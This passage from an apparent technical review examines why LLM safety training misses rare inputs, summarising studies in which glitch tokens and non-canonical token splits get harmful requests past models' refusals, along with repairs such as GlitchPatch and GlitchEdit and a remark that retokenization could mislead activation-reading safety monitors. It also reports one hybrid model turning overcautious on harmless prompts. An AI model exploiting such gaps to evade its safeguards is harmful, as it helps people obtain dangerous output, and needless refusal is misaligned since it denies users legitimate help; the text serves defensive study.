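Developers disagree about whether to apply weight decay to embeddings. *OLMoE* (2024) reports slightly better performance with decay, whereas *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's developers turned it off because it made embeddings very small and training less stable. In *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) found that decaying embeddings slightly worsened their small networks' predictions. With or without decay, an absent token's input embedding in an untied model carries no learned meaning.

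Weight decay has much less effect in safety training, which is far shorter than pretraining. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay strength of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink the embedding of a token absent from the training data by only 0.1%.

Some developers don't train the embeddings during safety training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small matrices that it adds to some of the model's weights, and usually leaves everything else frozen, including the embeddings. Even a token that occurs in every safety example then keeps the embedding it had before.

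### How often a rare token appears in safety data

Suppose a token makes up one in every 100 million tokens of ordinary text, and a developer has 10 million tokens of safety data. If the safety data resembles ordinary text, the expected number of occurrences is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^(10⁷) ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 million tokens. In 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text, the same token would occur about 150,000 times, probably often enough for the model to learn what it means. A token can therefore be familiar to a model and still be absent from its safety data.

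The true chance is probably below 10%. Rare tokens cluster, so a token's few occurrences may all fall in one or two documents. Ten million tokens is also a lot of safety data. CoCoNot contributes roughly 13,000 examples and preference pairs to Olmo 3's training, and they would have to average about 760 tokens each to reach that total. Even if a token does appear once, it may be in a harmless example, which teaches the model nothing about refusing.

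Liu and colleagues sampled 8,000 documents from each of several real training datasets and looked for near-zero tokens. They found none in English fine-tuning data, English web text, code or mathematics. In Aya, a multilingual fine-tuning collection, they estimated that 11% to 19% of batches of 128 examples would contain at least one. So whether training reaches these tokens depends heavily on which languages the developer includes.

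Including rare inputs in safety training may not be enough for some newer models, which replace much of the attention mechanism with gated recurrences, a way of carrying information through a long text with less computation. In these models, a near-zero embedding can produce a gradient so large that it overflows the number format. Standard training software then sets the gradient for the whole batch to zero, so the model learns nothing from that batch. This happened on 19.8% of steps when Liu and colleagues trained one such model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on Telugu text. The same fault could discard safety examples in Telugu without any error message. In ordinary transformers, it occurs only when the token with the near-zero embedding comes first in the text.

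### Refusal in the shared layers

A token's absence from the safety data matters less if the model learned its meaning during pretraining. Suppose the safety data has many refusals of requests for help robbing houses but never contains the word "burgle". Pretraining has taught the model to treat "burgle" much like "rob", so the later layers produce similar activations for a request that uses either word. Safety training that changes how those layers respond to "rob" requests should also change how they respond to "burgle" requests.

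There is good evidence that much of what safety training teaches is in these layers. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of models, each with a safety-trained model and a matching one without that training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and tested the hybrid on up to 30 harmful prompts per benchmark that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which processes each position separately.

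| Model pair | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | attention | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MLP | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B | attention | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B | MLP | 21 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

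None of these hybrids had the safety-trained model's embeddings, yet copying the MLP weights alone restored more than half of the refusals in five of six tests. The sixth result was 4 of 30, so the MLP weights aren't always enough. In the first pair, copying them also made the model somewhat overcautious, and it refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

Other studies compare a model's weights before and after training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found the largest relative changes in two of the three MLP matrices, particularly in deeper layers. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO changed some weights in every layer but left 70% to 80% of each layer's weights unchanged. A large change in a weight doesn't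 prove that the weight matters for refusal, so the copying experiment is stronger evidence.

Results with adapters also show that refusal training can act mainly on a model's layers. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that training a model on refusals with LoRA shifted its activations more on jailbreak prompts, and less on harmless ones, than training all the weights did.

The refusal decision forms near the end of the prompt, which also helps safety training generalise to rare inputs. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. The classifiers did poorly through most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, likewise measured the refusal decision at the markers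 that separate the user's message from the reply. Those markers occur in every safety example, so safety training covers them thoroughly, whatever the user typed. A rare token therefore affects refusal mainly by changing the information about the request that reaches the markers.

### The harmfulness direction

Researchers can test whether that information arrives by looking at the model's activations. The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who applied it to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at a chosen layer and position. If a(t) is the activation for prompt t, H the set of harmful prompts and N the set of harmless ones, the two averages are

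μ = (1/|H|) · Σ a(t), summed over every t in H,

ν = (1/|N|) · Σ a(t), summed over every t in N,

and the direction is their difference, r = μ − ν. Any new prompt then has a score

s(t) = a(t) · r / ‖r‖,

which measures how far its activation lies towards the harmful side.

Suppose activations had two dimensions instead of thousands. If the harmful prompts average (5, 2) and the harmless ones average (1, −1), then r is the difference, (4, 3), which has length 5. The harmful average scores (5·4 + 2·3)/5 = 5.2, and the harmless average scores 0.2. A new prompt with the activation (4, 1) scores 3.8, which is closer to the harmful average.

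To test a rare input, researchers compute r from ordinary prompts, then use it to score harmful and harmless requests that contain the rare input. If the harmful requests still score clearly higher but the model stops refusing them, it has detected the harm but failed to act on it. If the two groups' scores overlap, the model may not have detected the harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) used this test across 23 languages and found many cases where the model detected harm but did not refuse.

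Arditi and colleagues call r the refusal direction, because changing activations along it changes whether the model refuses. The test has a weakness because a safety-trained model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers most of the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages mixes recognising harm with preparing to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that separates the two by measuring harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the markers after it. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

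Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Safety refusals resembled each other more than refusals of requests the model could not fulfil. A low score on one direction is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to recognize harm, but a clear separation between harmful and harmless requests is good evidence that it did recognize it.

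### The mismatched generalization hypothesis

A safety-trained model may understand more than it has learned to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this "mismatched generalization" in *Jailbroken*. Pretraining uses a much larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that the safety data never covers, and it may use them without its usual caution. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused some harmful requests in plain English but answered them when they were written in unusual forms. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models larger could widen the gap between their abilities and their safety training if that training did not broaden too.

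"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" infers gaps in safety training from models' behaviour, without being able to check what the safety data contained. The paper also proposes a second cause of harmful answers, "competing objectives", in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. A harmful answer to an unusual prompt therefore doesn't by itself show that safety training failed to cover that kind of prompt.

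Later research on models' internals supports part of the hypothesis. Reblitz-Richardson tracked OLMo-3 through training and measured how closely its earlier internal directions matched later ones, on a scale where 1 is identical. By the end of pretraining, the directions that represent moral content had reached 0.999 similarity to their final pretrained form. Fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and later training did not change them. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the base model, compared with about 0.07 for a strict estimate of chance. In this model, at least, moral understanding came from pretraining and most of the refusal decision came afterwards, so moral understanding could cover more inputs than refusal does.

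But models have a weak tendency to refuse harmful queries even before safety training. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found that three base models refused between 16% and 48% of such queries. In each model, they looked for the MLP neurons responsible and identified a small set containing less than 1% of the model's parameters. Disabling those neurons raised the unsafe-output rate on HarmBench from 33–48% to 88–91%, while disabling the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. The tendency to refuse perhaps comes from refusals in pretraining text, and it could extend to inputs that the safety data lacks.

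The two studies are compatible if safety training adds a new decision mechanism on top of a weak existing one. But they examined different models, and a direction in activations is different from a set of neurons. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search, the sets of neurons they found shared only 26% of their members, so neither study has located a single part of the model that is responsible for every refusal.

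The hypothesis also predates models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model might work out what an unusual request means while reasoning, and then refuse it. But Ri and colleagues found that the outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning, and that turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. These prompts came from safety benchmarks, and reasoning may matter more when a model has to decode a request to understand it.

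### Understood requests and unreadable tokens

Familiarity from pretraining and coverage by safety training are separate properties, and together they give four cases.

| | Covered by safety training | Not covered by safety training |
|---|---|---|
| **Known from pretraining** | An ordinary request in English. The model understands it and refuses if it is harmful. | A request in a language or encoding that the model reads well but has not learned to refuse in. The model understands it and may answer. |
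| **Unknown from pretraining** | A reserved token that developers first use in fine-tuning, such as a chat marker. The model learns how to respond to it from fine-tuning alone. | An under-trained token. The model misreads or ignores it and responds to the rest of the request. |

The main danger is a request that the model understands well enough to help with but has not learned to refuse. If a request consists entirely of tokens the model cannot read, the model has no instruction to follow. Its reply may be strange, but it is unlikely to help someone planning harm.

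In practice, an under-trained token is more likely to appear among ordinary words. If it replaces the word that makes the request harmful, the model has to infer the meaning from context or answer a different question. If it is added to the request without replacing anything, it mostly adds noise, and the model can still process the request and detect the harm in the shared layers.

Noise can still change the outcome when the decision is close. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 3. If noise lowers every score by 1, the average harmful request drops to 4.2 and the model still refuses it, but the request at 3.8 drops to 2.8 and the model answers it. An added token should therefore be most likely to get past a refusal when the model was only just refusing the request. Noise that raises scores would make the model refuse some harmless requests.

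How much noise a token adds probably depends on its embedding after training. Liu and colleagues show that when a near-zero embedding enters a transformer in the middle of a text, the first attention layer fills its position with information from earlier tokens, so such a token may behave almost like a blank. In a tied model, an under-trained token keeps an embedding of normal length that has little to do with its meaning, which could disturb the surrounding text more.

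Partly trained tokens lie between the two rows of the table. A model learns a token well from 150,000 occurrences in pretraining and cannot read one that never occurred. After a few dozen occurrences, it might associate a word with roughly the right subject without learning that the word names something dangerous. It could then help with a request that it would have refused in more familiar words.

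## Harmful requests that contain glitch tokens

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2026) gives the highest figure for how much glitch tokens can weaken refusals. When the researchers used glitch tokens to get around models' safety training, the average unsafe-output rate was 96.36%. Repairing the tokens by editing their embeddings lowered the rate to 2.87%, and the models' overall performance held up. The researchers also found safety risks in commercial models and in moderation systems, which screen text for harmful content, and reported the problem to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

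The abstract of that study gives no rate for the same requests without a glitch token, so it is hard to know how much of the 96.36% is due to the tokens. Some models answer many harmful requests written in plain English, and a prompt designed to exploit a weakness may work partly because of its wording. The rate after repair is the closest thing to a baseline, but its usefulness depends on what the repair changes.

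### A test with randomly drawn tokens

In October 2026, the GlitchPatch study ran a simpler test. Tang and colleagues prepared 1,000 harmful requests for each of three open models and inserted a glitch token into each request. They drew the tokens at random from all those the model had failed to repeat, spell or count. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, judged the replies.

They then ran the requests again with each of four repairs. GlitchProber corrects activations while the model runs, GlitchCleaner adds a small trained component, GlitchEdit changes the token's embedding, and GlitchPatch swaps the token for smaller ones that spell the same text. If a repair didn't work for a token, the model received that token unchanged. The table gives the unsafe-output rates.

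| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 19.6% | 14.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 21.2% | 15.6% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

Each model was tested on 1,000 requests, so the differences between the models before repair are unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral-7B, the oldest of the three, has the highest rate in every column, and Llama-3.1-70B has the lowest. This pattern would be expected if the models also differ in how often they answer harmful requests without glitch tokens.

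The models could write at most 64 tokens per reply, roughly 50 English words. That is usually enough to show whether a model refuses, but a detailed harmful answer takes longer, so the judge often had only the opening to assess. It may have passed some replies that would have become harmful later, and flagged others that began by agreeing but would have contained nothing useful.

The study also reports no refusal rates, so garbled or off-topic replies count as safe. Such replies may be common, because Li and colleagues found that models most often reacted to glitch tokens with spelling mistakes and random characters. In one of their examples, an older OpenAI model started discussing curry in reply to a question about the game studio Nitrome that lacked the space after "The". The glitch tokens may therefore have prevented more refusals than the 23.4% suggests.

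### Spelling the token out as a partial control

The GlitchPatch study lacks the simplest control, which is to send the same requests without the glitch tokens, so its results don't show how much the tokens increased harmful answers. If Mistral-7B answers 25% of the plain requests harmfully, the tokens added about 6 percentage points to its rate, but if it answers only 5% of them harmfully, the tokens added about 26.

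GlitchPatch provides a partial control. It might replace the single token "fortawesome" with the tokens "fort" and "awesome", with no space between them. The letters in the request and the model's weights stay the same. With this replacement, the average unsafe-output rate fell from 23.4% to 6.1%. The wording of the requests therefore cannot explain most of the unsafe replies, because about 17 of the 23 percentage points depend on how the tokenizer encodes one short string.

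Tang and colleagues chose the replacements by how well the model could then repeat, spell and count the string. They used no harmful requests in making that choice, so they didn't tune the replacements to this test.

GlitchPatch makes the input slightly longer, which might affect refusals. GlitchEdit avoids this problem by changing only the glitch token's embedding, which keeps the number and order of the tokens the same. It still reduced the average rate to 8.8%. The two repairs are good evidence that the way these models represent glitch tokens causes many of the unsafe replies.

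Neither repair shows what the models would do without the string, though. An odd string in the middle of a request might make a model more or less cautious, however the tokenizer splits it. GlitchPatch also gives the model a split that its tokenizer would never produce, which could itself affect refusals.

Some of the remaining unsafe replies probably come from tokens that GlitchPatch failed to repair. Let f be the share of glitch tokens that a repair fixes, r₀ the unsafe-output rate before repair, and r the overall rate afterwards. If the tokens it didn't fix are as harmful as before, the rate r₁ for the fixed tokens follows from

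r = f · r₁ + (1 − f) · r₀.

GlitchPatch fixed 81.5% of Mistral-7B's glitch tokens, so 9.2 = 0.815 · r₁ + 0.185 · 30.9, which gives r₁ ≈ 4.3%. The same calculation gives 2.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. Rates this low could be largely due to errors by the judge, which disagreed with human annotators on 7% of a small sample.

For GlitchCleaner, the calculation gives a much higher rate. Even the tokens it fixed in Qwen3.8-27B would have led to unsafe replies about 11% of the time. GlitchCleaner fixed 74% of that model's glitch tokens, compared with 60% for GlitchEdit, but its unsafe-output rate was 14.1%, compared with 7.6% for GlitchEdit. Tang and colleagues note that GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly, which may explain its lower rate. The result also suggests that a model can learn to repeat, spell and count a token and still fail to refuse a harmful request that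 contains it.

A repair could also lower the unsafe-output rate by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, and the study has no matched harmless requests to rule this out. Its results on ordinary questions make this explanation unlikely for GlitchPatch. Across ten models and four standard benchmarks, GlitchPatch changed the tokens in 489 questions. Five answers went from wrong to right, and two went from right to wrong.

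### Which tokens led to unsafe replies

Most of the tokens in this test were probably not under-trained. Land and Bartolo found 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, whereas Llama-3.1-70B has 15,878 glitch tokens. If the larger model has about as many under-trained tokens as the smaller one, a randomly chosen glitch token would be under-trained about 3.5% of the time, or in about 35 of 1,000 requests.

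Llama-3.1-70B gave 173 unsafe replies. Even if each of the 35 under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo counted had led to one unsafe reply, the other 138 would have involved tokens that the model saw reasonably often in training. The model might have given some of those 138 replies without any glitch token. Land and Bartolo's count is probably too low, but the true number would have to be about five times as large for under-trained tokens to account for every unsafe reply.

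Other research also suggests that a token doesn't have to be rare to weaken refusals. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* that some very common tokens weaken refusals in open models, probably because of the contexts in which those tokens appeared during pretraining.

Most glitch tokens did not lead to an unsafe reply, even though most of them caused errors in ordinary tasks. Tang and colleagues asked models to answer a question about something whose name contains a glitch token, copy a sentence containing one, and complete a piece of code containing one. Llama-3.1-70B failed at least one of these tasks for 67.4% of the tokens they sampled, but it gave unsafe replies to 17.3% of the harmful requests.

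Another of their experiments helps explain how a glitch token can weaken a refusal without making the request unreadable. For each of the three models in the safety test, they put 500 glitch tokens into sentences and asked questions about the nearby words. The models answered 89.4% of the questions correctly without any repair and 89.3% with GlitchPatch, so the glitch tokens apparently did very little to stop them understanding the surrounding text. The tokens did cause some disturbance, because the models' prediction error on the 32 tokens after a glitch token fell by an average of 3.8% once GlitchPatch had replaced it.

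A model can therefore probably still read most of a harmful request that contains a glitch token, and a small disturbance could be enough to change a close decision about whether to refuse. The GlitchPatch study measured only the models' replies, not their activations, so it cannot show whether the models recognised the harm in the requests they answered.

People rarely type glitch tokens by accident. In the four benchmarks, an average of 1.9% of questions contained one. If harmful requests contain them equally often, repairing the tokens with GlitchPatch would lower the overall unsafe-output rate by only about 0.3 percentage points (1.9% of 17.3 points). The main risk comes from people who add the tokens on purpose.

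### Transfer between models with different tokenizers

In the USENIX study, Tang and colleagues found that the safety risks transfer across model families and tokenizers. They treat this as a sign that the problem is widespread, but it also makes under-trained embeddings a less convincing explanation.

A string may be a single under-trained token in model A but three common tokens in model B, which uses a different tokenizer. Model B has good embeddings for those three tokens because they appeared often in its training data. Each model has its own embeddings, so if the string helps to get a harmful answer from model B, the bad embedding in model A can't be the reason.

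The GlitchPatch results make this more puzzling. Splitting a glitch token into well-trained pieces removed most of the unsafe replies within a single model. A different tokenizer often splits the string in a similar way, so the effect should be weaker in a second model that uses one. The comparison is loose, because GlitchPatch tests up to eight splits of each token and keeps the best, while a tokenizer applies fixed rules.

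Overlapping vocabularies could explain part of the transfer. Because Llama 3 and Qwen build on an OpenAI tokenizer, the same string can be a single token in models from three companies. If all three companies left similar text out of their training data, that token could be under-trained in all three models. Under-training would explain transfer between these models well, but not transfer to a model that splits the string into common tokens.

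The string itself may also be unusual. A Reddit username or a fragment of website code is unlikely to appear in a safety dataset, whether the model receives it as one token or five. In that case, safety training has failed to cover a kind of text, and the quality of any one embedding matters less.

Another possible explanation is that the rest of the prompt causes most of the effect. If a prompt's wording gets past the refusals of several models, the glitch token's effect will seem to transfer even if the token contributes nothing. The missing baseline therefore matters even more for the transfer results than for the results within a single model.

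These explanations predict different results. If under-trained embeddings are responsible, the rate of unsafe outputs should be much higher in models where the string is a single under-trained token. If unusual text is responsible, random strings of the same length should have a similar effect. If the wording of the prompt is responsible, removing the string should make little difference.

The results for moderation systems are even harder to interpret. These systems label text as harmful or harmless and don't refuse requests, so a missed request means that the system failed to detect the harm. A system built from an existing language model may inherit that model's vocabulary and under-trained tokens, which could explain the missed requests. Misses by a system with an unrelated tokenizer would need another explanation.

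If glitch tokens can mislead a moderation system, they might also mislead a judge model. The judge in the GlitchPatch test usually agreed with the human annotators, so such errors were probably too rare to change the main result.

### Why the two averages differ

The GlitchPatch study describes its 23.4% average as reproducing earlier findings. Like the earlier studies, it found that models often answer harmful requests containing glitch tokens, but its rate is only about a quarter of the 96.36% in the USENIX study.

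One likely reason is the choice of tokens. Suppose one glitch token in five leads to an unsafe reply 96% of the time, and the other four do so 5% of the time. Researchers who tested randomly chosen tokens would then find an average rate of 0.2 · 96 + 0.8 · 5 = 23.2%, while researchers who tested only the most effective tokens on the same model would report 96%.

The repair results suggest that the tokens in the USENIX study differed from a random sample. GlitchEdit reduced the unsafe-output rate from 96.36% to 2.87% in that study, but only from 23.4% to 8.8% in the GlitchPatch study, where it fixed about 60% of the three models' glitch tokens. If it had fixed 60% of the tokens in the USENIX study and left the others as harmful as before, the rate after repair would have been about 39%. To reach 2.87%, it must have worked on nearly all of them. Perhaps the tokens the researchers chose, or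 the models, were easier to repair. The researchers may also have kept edits that restored refusals without making the token pass the repeating, spelling and counting tests.

The number of attempts per request can also have a large effect on the reported rate of unsafe replies. If each attempt has a 23.4% chance of an unsafe reply and the attempts are independent, at least one of 12 replies will be unsafe about 96% of the time. Researchers who count a request as unsafe when any attempt succeeds will therefore report a much higher rate than those who count a single reply, as the GlitchPatch study does.

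The prompts probably differed too. Tang and colleagues describe the USENIX tests as using "straightforward exploitation methods", while in the GlitchPatch study they inserted a random token into each request. The 23.4% is therefore a better estimate for a typical glitch token. The 96.36% may be closer to what a deliberate attacker could achieve, although part of it could come from the attacker's wording.

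### Results from one research group

The GlitchPatch study shares five of its six authors with the USENIX study, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Each paper also introduces a new repair, which looks more useful if the problem is severe before the repair and mostly gone afterwards. The results may still be right, but the researchers had many reasonable options for tokens, prompts and judging, and their choices can change the numbers a lot.

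Results for GlitchProber show how much such choices can matter. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reported an average repair rate of 50.06% for its method. When Tang and colleagues ran the method on ten models, it fixed an average of 24.63% of glitch tokens. The two teams used different models and may have used different standards for a successful repair, so both figures may be correct. The comparison between repairs in the safety test could also change if another team ran it.

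The GlitchPatch study cites Li and colleagues, a separate group, for a link between glitch tokens and unsafe output. They found that glitch tokens can cause bizarre and sometimes offensive replies. But they used only the repeating, spelling and counting tasks and took steps to stop refusals from interfering, so their work is not an independent test of whether glitch tokens weaken refusals.

Another team could run such a test fairly easily. All three models in the safety test have open weights, and Tang and colleagues plan to release their code and data. Running the same requests without the glitch tokens would take only 3,000 more replies of up to 64 tokens each.

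## Familiar text split into unfamiliar tokens

A request written entirely in common words can still reach a model as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. A vocabulary usually allows many tokenizations of the same text, but models normally train only on the canonical one. If a model can interpret the others but has learned to refuse the request only in its canonical form, its safety training has a gap that a search for under-trained tokens would miss.

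### Counting the ways to split a word

The toy vocabulary built earlier from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest" has ten letters, the end mark and five merged entries: "es", "est", "est·", "lo" and "low". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, give a recursion that counts the ways to split a word with any vocabulary. Let W(i) be the number of ways to split the part of the word that starts at position i. Then W is 1 at the end of the word, and everywhere else

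W(i) = Σ W(j), summed over every later position j where the characters from i up to j form a vocabulary entry.

We can count the ways to split "lowest·" by working backwards from the end of the word. The endings "·", "t·" and "st·" can each be split in only one way. The ending "est·" has four splits, because its first piece can be "e", "es", "est" or "est·". Adding "w" and then "o" in front leaves the count at four, because the only vocabulary entry that starts with either letter is the letter itself. The whole word can start with "l", "lo" or "low", each with four ways to split the rest, for a total of 12. One of these is canonical, and the other 11 never appear when a model is trained in the usual way.

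If no token crosses a word boundary, the number of ways to split a text is the product of the number of ways to split each word. Two copies of "lowest" have 144 splits, and ten copies have about 62 billion. A string of n characters has n − 1 places to cut, so it has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits.

With real tokenizers, the number of valid tokenizations also depends on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that a typical Gujarati sentence has about 10⁶⁰ valid tokenizations in Gemma-3's vocabulary but only about 13 in Qwen3's. Qwen3's tokenizer already breaks Gujarati almost into single characters, so there is little left to split.

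### How well models read other splits

Zheng and colleagues used their count to choose uniformly at random from all the ways of splitting the canonical tokens further. They tested three instruction-tuned models on prompts split this way, using 20 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They also tested prompts split into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept, averaged across the benchmarks.

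| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did best on normal text also handled other splits best, and finer splits generally lowered scores more. The percentage of its score that a model keeps overstates how well the weaker models did, because a model can score points by guessing. On a set of easy science questions with four options, OLMo-2 fell from 85.4% with canonical tokenization to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its score, but guessing alone would give about 25%, so its lead over guessing shrank from about 60 points to 11.

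A model sometimes performs better with a non-canonical split. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". Grouping the digits from the right instead, as in 1,000,000, raised the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

### Where the robustness comes from

Zheng and colleagues traced most of the robustness to supervised fine-tuning. They gave character-level prompts to models from different stages of training and measured what share of the words in the replies were common English words. For base models, the share was at most 32%. One base model, asked for a recipe, began "I aam glade tio hear". Models wrote far more fluently after supervised fine-tuning.

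To find out which part of fine-tuning mattered, the researchers trained a small Llama base model several times, changing one feature each time. After ordinary fine-tuning, 79% of the words in its replies were common English words. This fell to 7% when they removed the markers that separate the prompt from the reply, and to 18% when they kept the markers but replaced the instructions and answers with single passages cut in two. The model apparently needs both the markers and examples in which one party answers another.

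The researchers propose that base and fine-tuned models both understand the split words but mistake them for misspellings. A base model continues the text in the same style, so it produces misspellings too. A fine-tuned model has learned to reply fluently whatever the prompt looks like. The base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B could both repeat more than 90% of words split into single characters, which supports this explanation. The researchers also showed the models a real misspelling next to a correct word split into characters and asked which was misspelled. The models scored 48% and 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That fits the explanation, but a model that was bad at spotting any misspelling would get a similar score.

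Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, studied the same ability inside OLMo-2-7B. They split programming prompts in different ways and compared the model's activations at the last token with those for the canonical split. The two moved closer together during pretraining in every layer they examined except the last. The model's success on re-split programming problems rose gradually during pretraining and jumped at supervised fine-tuning. Its success on normal prompts rose at the same times, so the jump may be partly due to the model getting better at programming.

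Both studies suggest that models learn to read unfamiliar splits in pretraining and to respond sensibly to them in fine-tuning. This is mildly encouraging for safety, because models also learn to refuse in fine-tuning. If fluent answering carries over to splits that the fine-tuning data never contained, refusal might too.

Zheng and colleagues found that unfamiliar tokens lowered models' performance less on questions with free-form answers than on multiple choice. They suggest that a model writing a longer answer can rely on its own words, which it produces in canonical tokens. Refusal may benefit less from this, because the decision to refuse forms near the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

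### Larger losses in other languages

Ghosh and Jyothi ran similar tests in 27 languages on six tasks, including mathematics problems and reading comprehension. When the text was split randomly, Gemma-3-12B lost an average of 9.9% of its normal score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7%. When it was split into single characters, the losses were 20.9%, 16.1% and 41.0% respectively. Llama-3.1-8B lost only about 12% in Zheng and colleagues' test with random splits. The two studies used different benchmarks, and Ghosh and Jyothi's splits could also cross the boundaries between canonical tokens, so language may not explain the whole difference.

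Ghosh and Jyothi report that re-splitting text lowers accuracy more where the canonical tokenization already uses more tokens per word. They tested this by predicting whether a model would answer a re-split science question correctly, given its answer to the normal version and the number of tokens per word. More tokens per word predicted worse results in all four languages for which they give figures, though the relation was strong in English and Chinese and about seven times weaker in Basque and Italian. When a tokenizer already splits a language almost into characters, further splitting can do little more damage. In Telugu, random splits lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 42.7% to 41.0%.

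Splitting text this way also increases the number of tokens, which could itself lower a model's accuracy. To check this, the researchers used only splits at most 5% longer than the canonical version. Accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, so the position of the cuts matters as well. In English, it fell only from 88.0% to 87.9%. A safety test that used only re-split English prompts could therefore miss problems in other languages.

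### When understanding survives better than refusal

As with other unfamiliar inputs, the main danger is a harmful request that the model understands but doesn't refuse. Suppose a model understands 93 out of 100 re-split harmful requests. If it refuses 99% of the requests it understands, it answers about one. If it refuses 80%, it answers about 19. A weaker model that understands 62 and has the same 80% refusal rate answers about 12. A model that understands re-split text better is more dangerous if its refusal rate doesn't also improve.

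Ghosh and Jyothi cite 2025 research that found some non-canonical tokenizations of harmful English requests got past models' safety training.

Most people who use closed models can't choose how their text is split, because the provider's tokenizer turns it into canonical tokens, as the LessWrong post *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* points out. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can give it any tokens they like. A provider whose interface accepts token numbers could prevent non-canonical splits by converting the numbers to text and tokenizing that text again.

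Unusual splits also arise without an attacker. Models sometimes generate non-canonical tokens, which then become part of their input as the conversation continues. In a comment on the LessWrong post, one researcher reported that these made up 0% to 5% of a model's output, depending on the context. Changing a tokenizer after pretraining also changes how the model receives familiar text, and some fixes deliberately replace glitch tokens with smaller pieces.

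Converting tokens to text and back can change the tokens. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this problem in training agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. If developers save an agent's output as text and tokenize it again for training, the new tokens may differ from the ones the agent wrote. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, therefore added an option to return the original token numbers. The same mismatch could mislead a safety monitor that reads activations, because it might analyse tokens that the model never processed.

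### Training on varied splits

The obvious fix is to train the model on many splits of the same text. *StochasTok* (2025) repeatedly picks a token at random and replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same text. The developer sets the number of splits as a proportion α of the original number of tokens. With α = 0.5, a text of 20 tokens gets 10 splits and grows to 30 tokens.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found that this method favours some splits and can never produce others. In their example, the vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution". Cutting one token in two at each step can't turn "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because the first cut would leave a piece that isn't in the vocabulary. Their alternative, Uniform-k, samples with equal probability from all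 splits of the whole text at a given distance from the canonical one.

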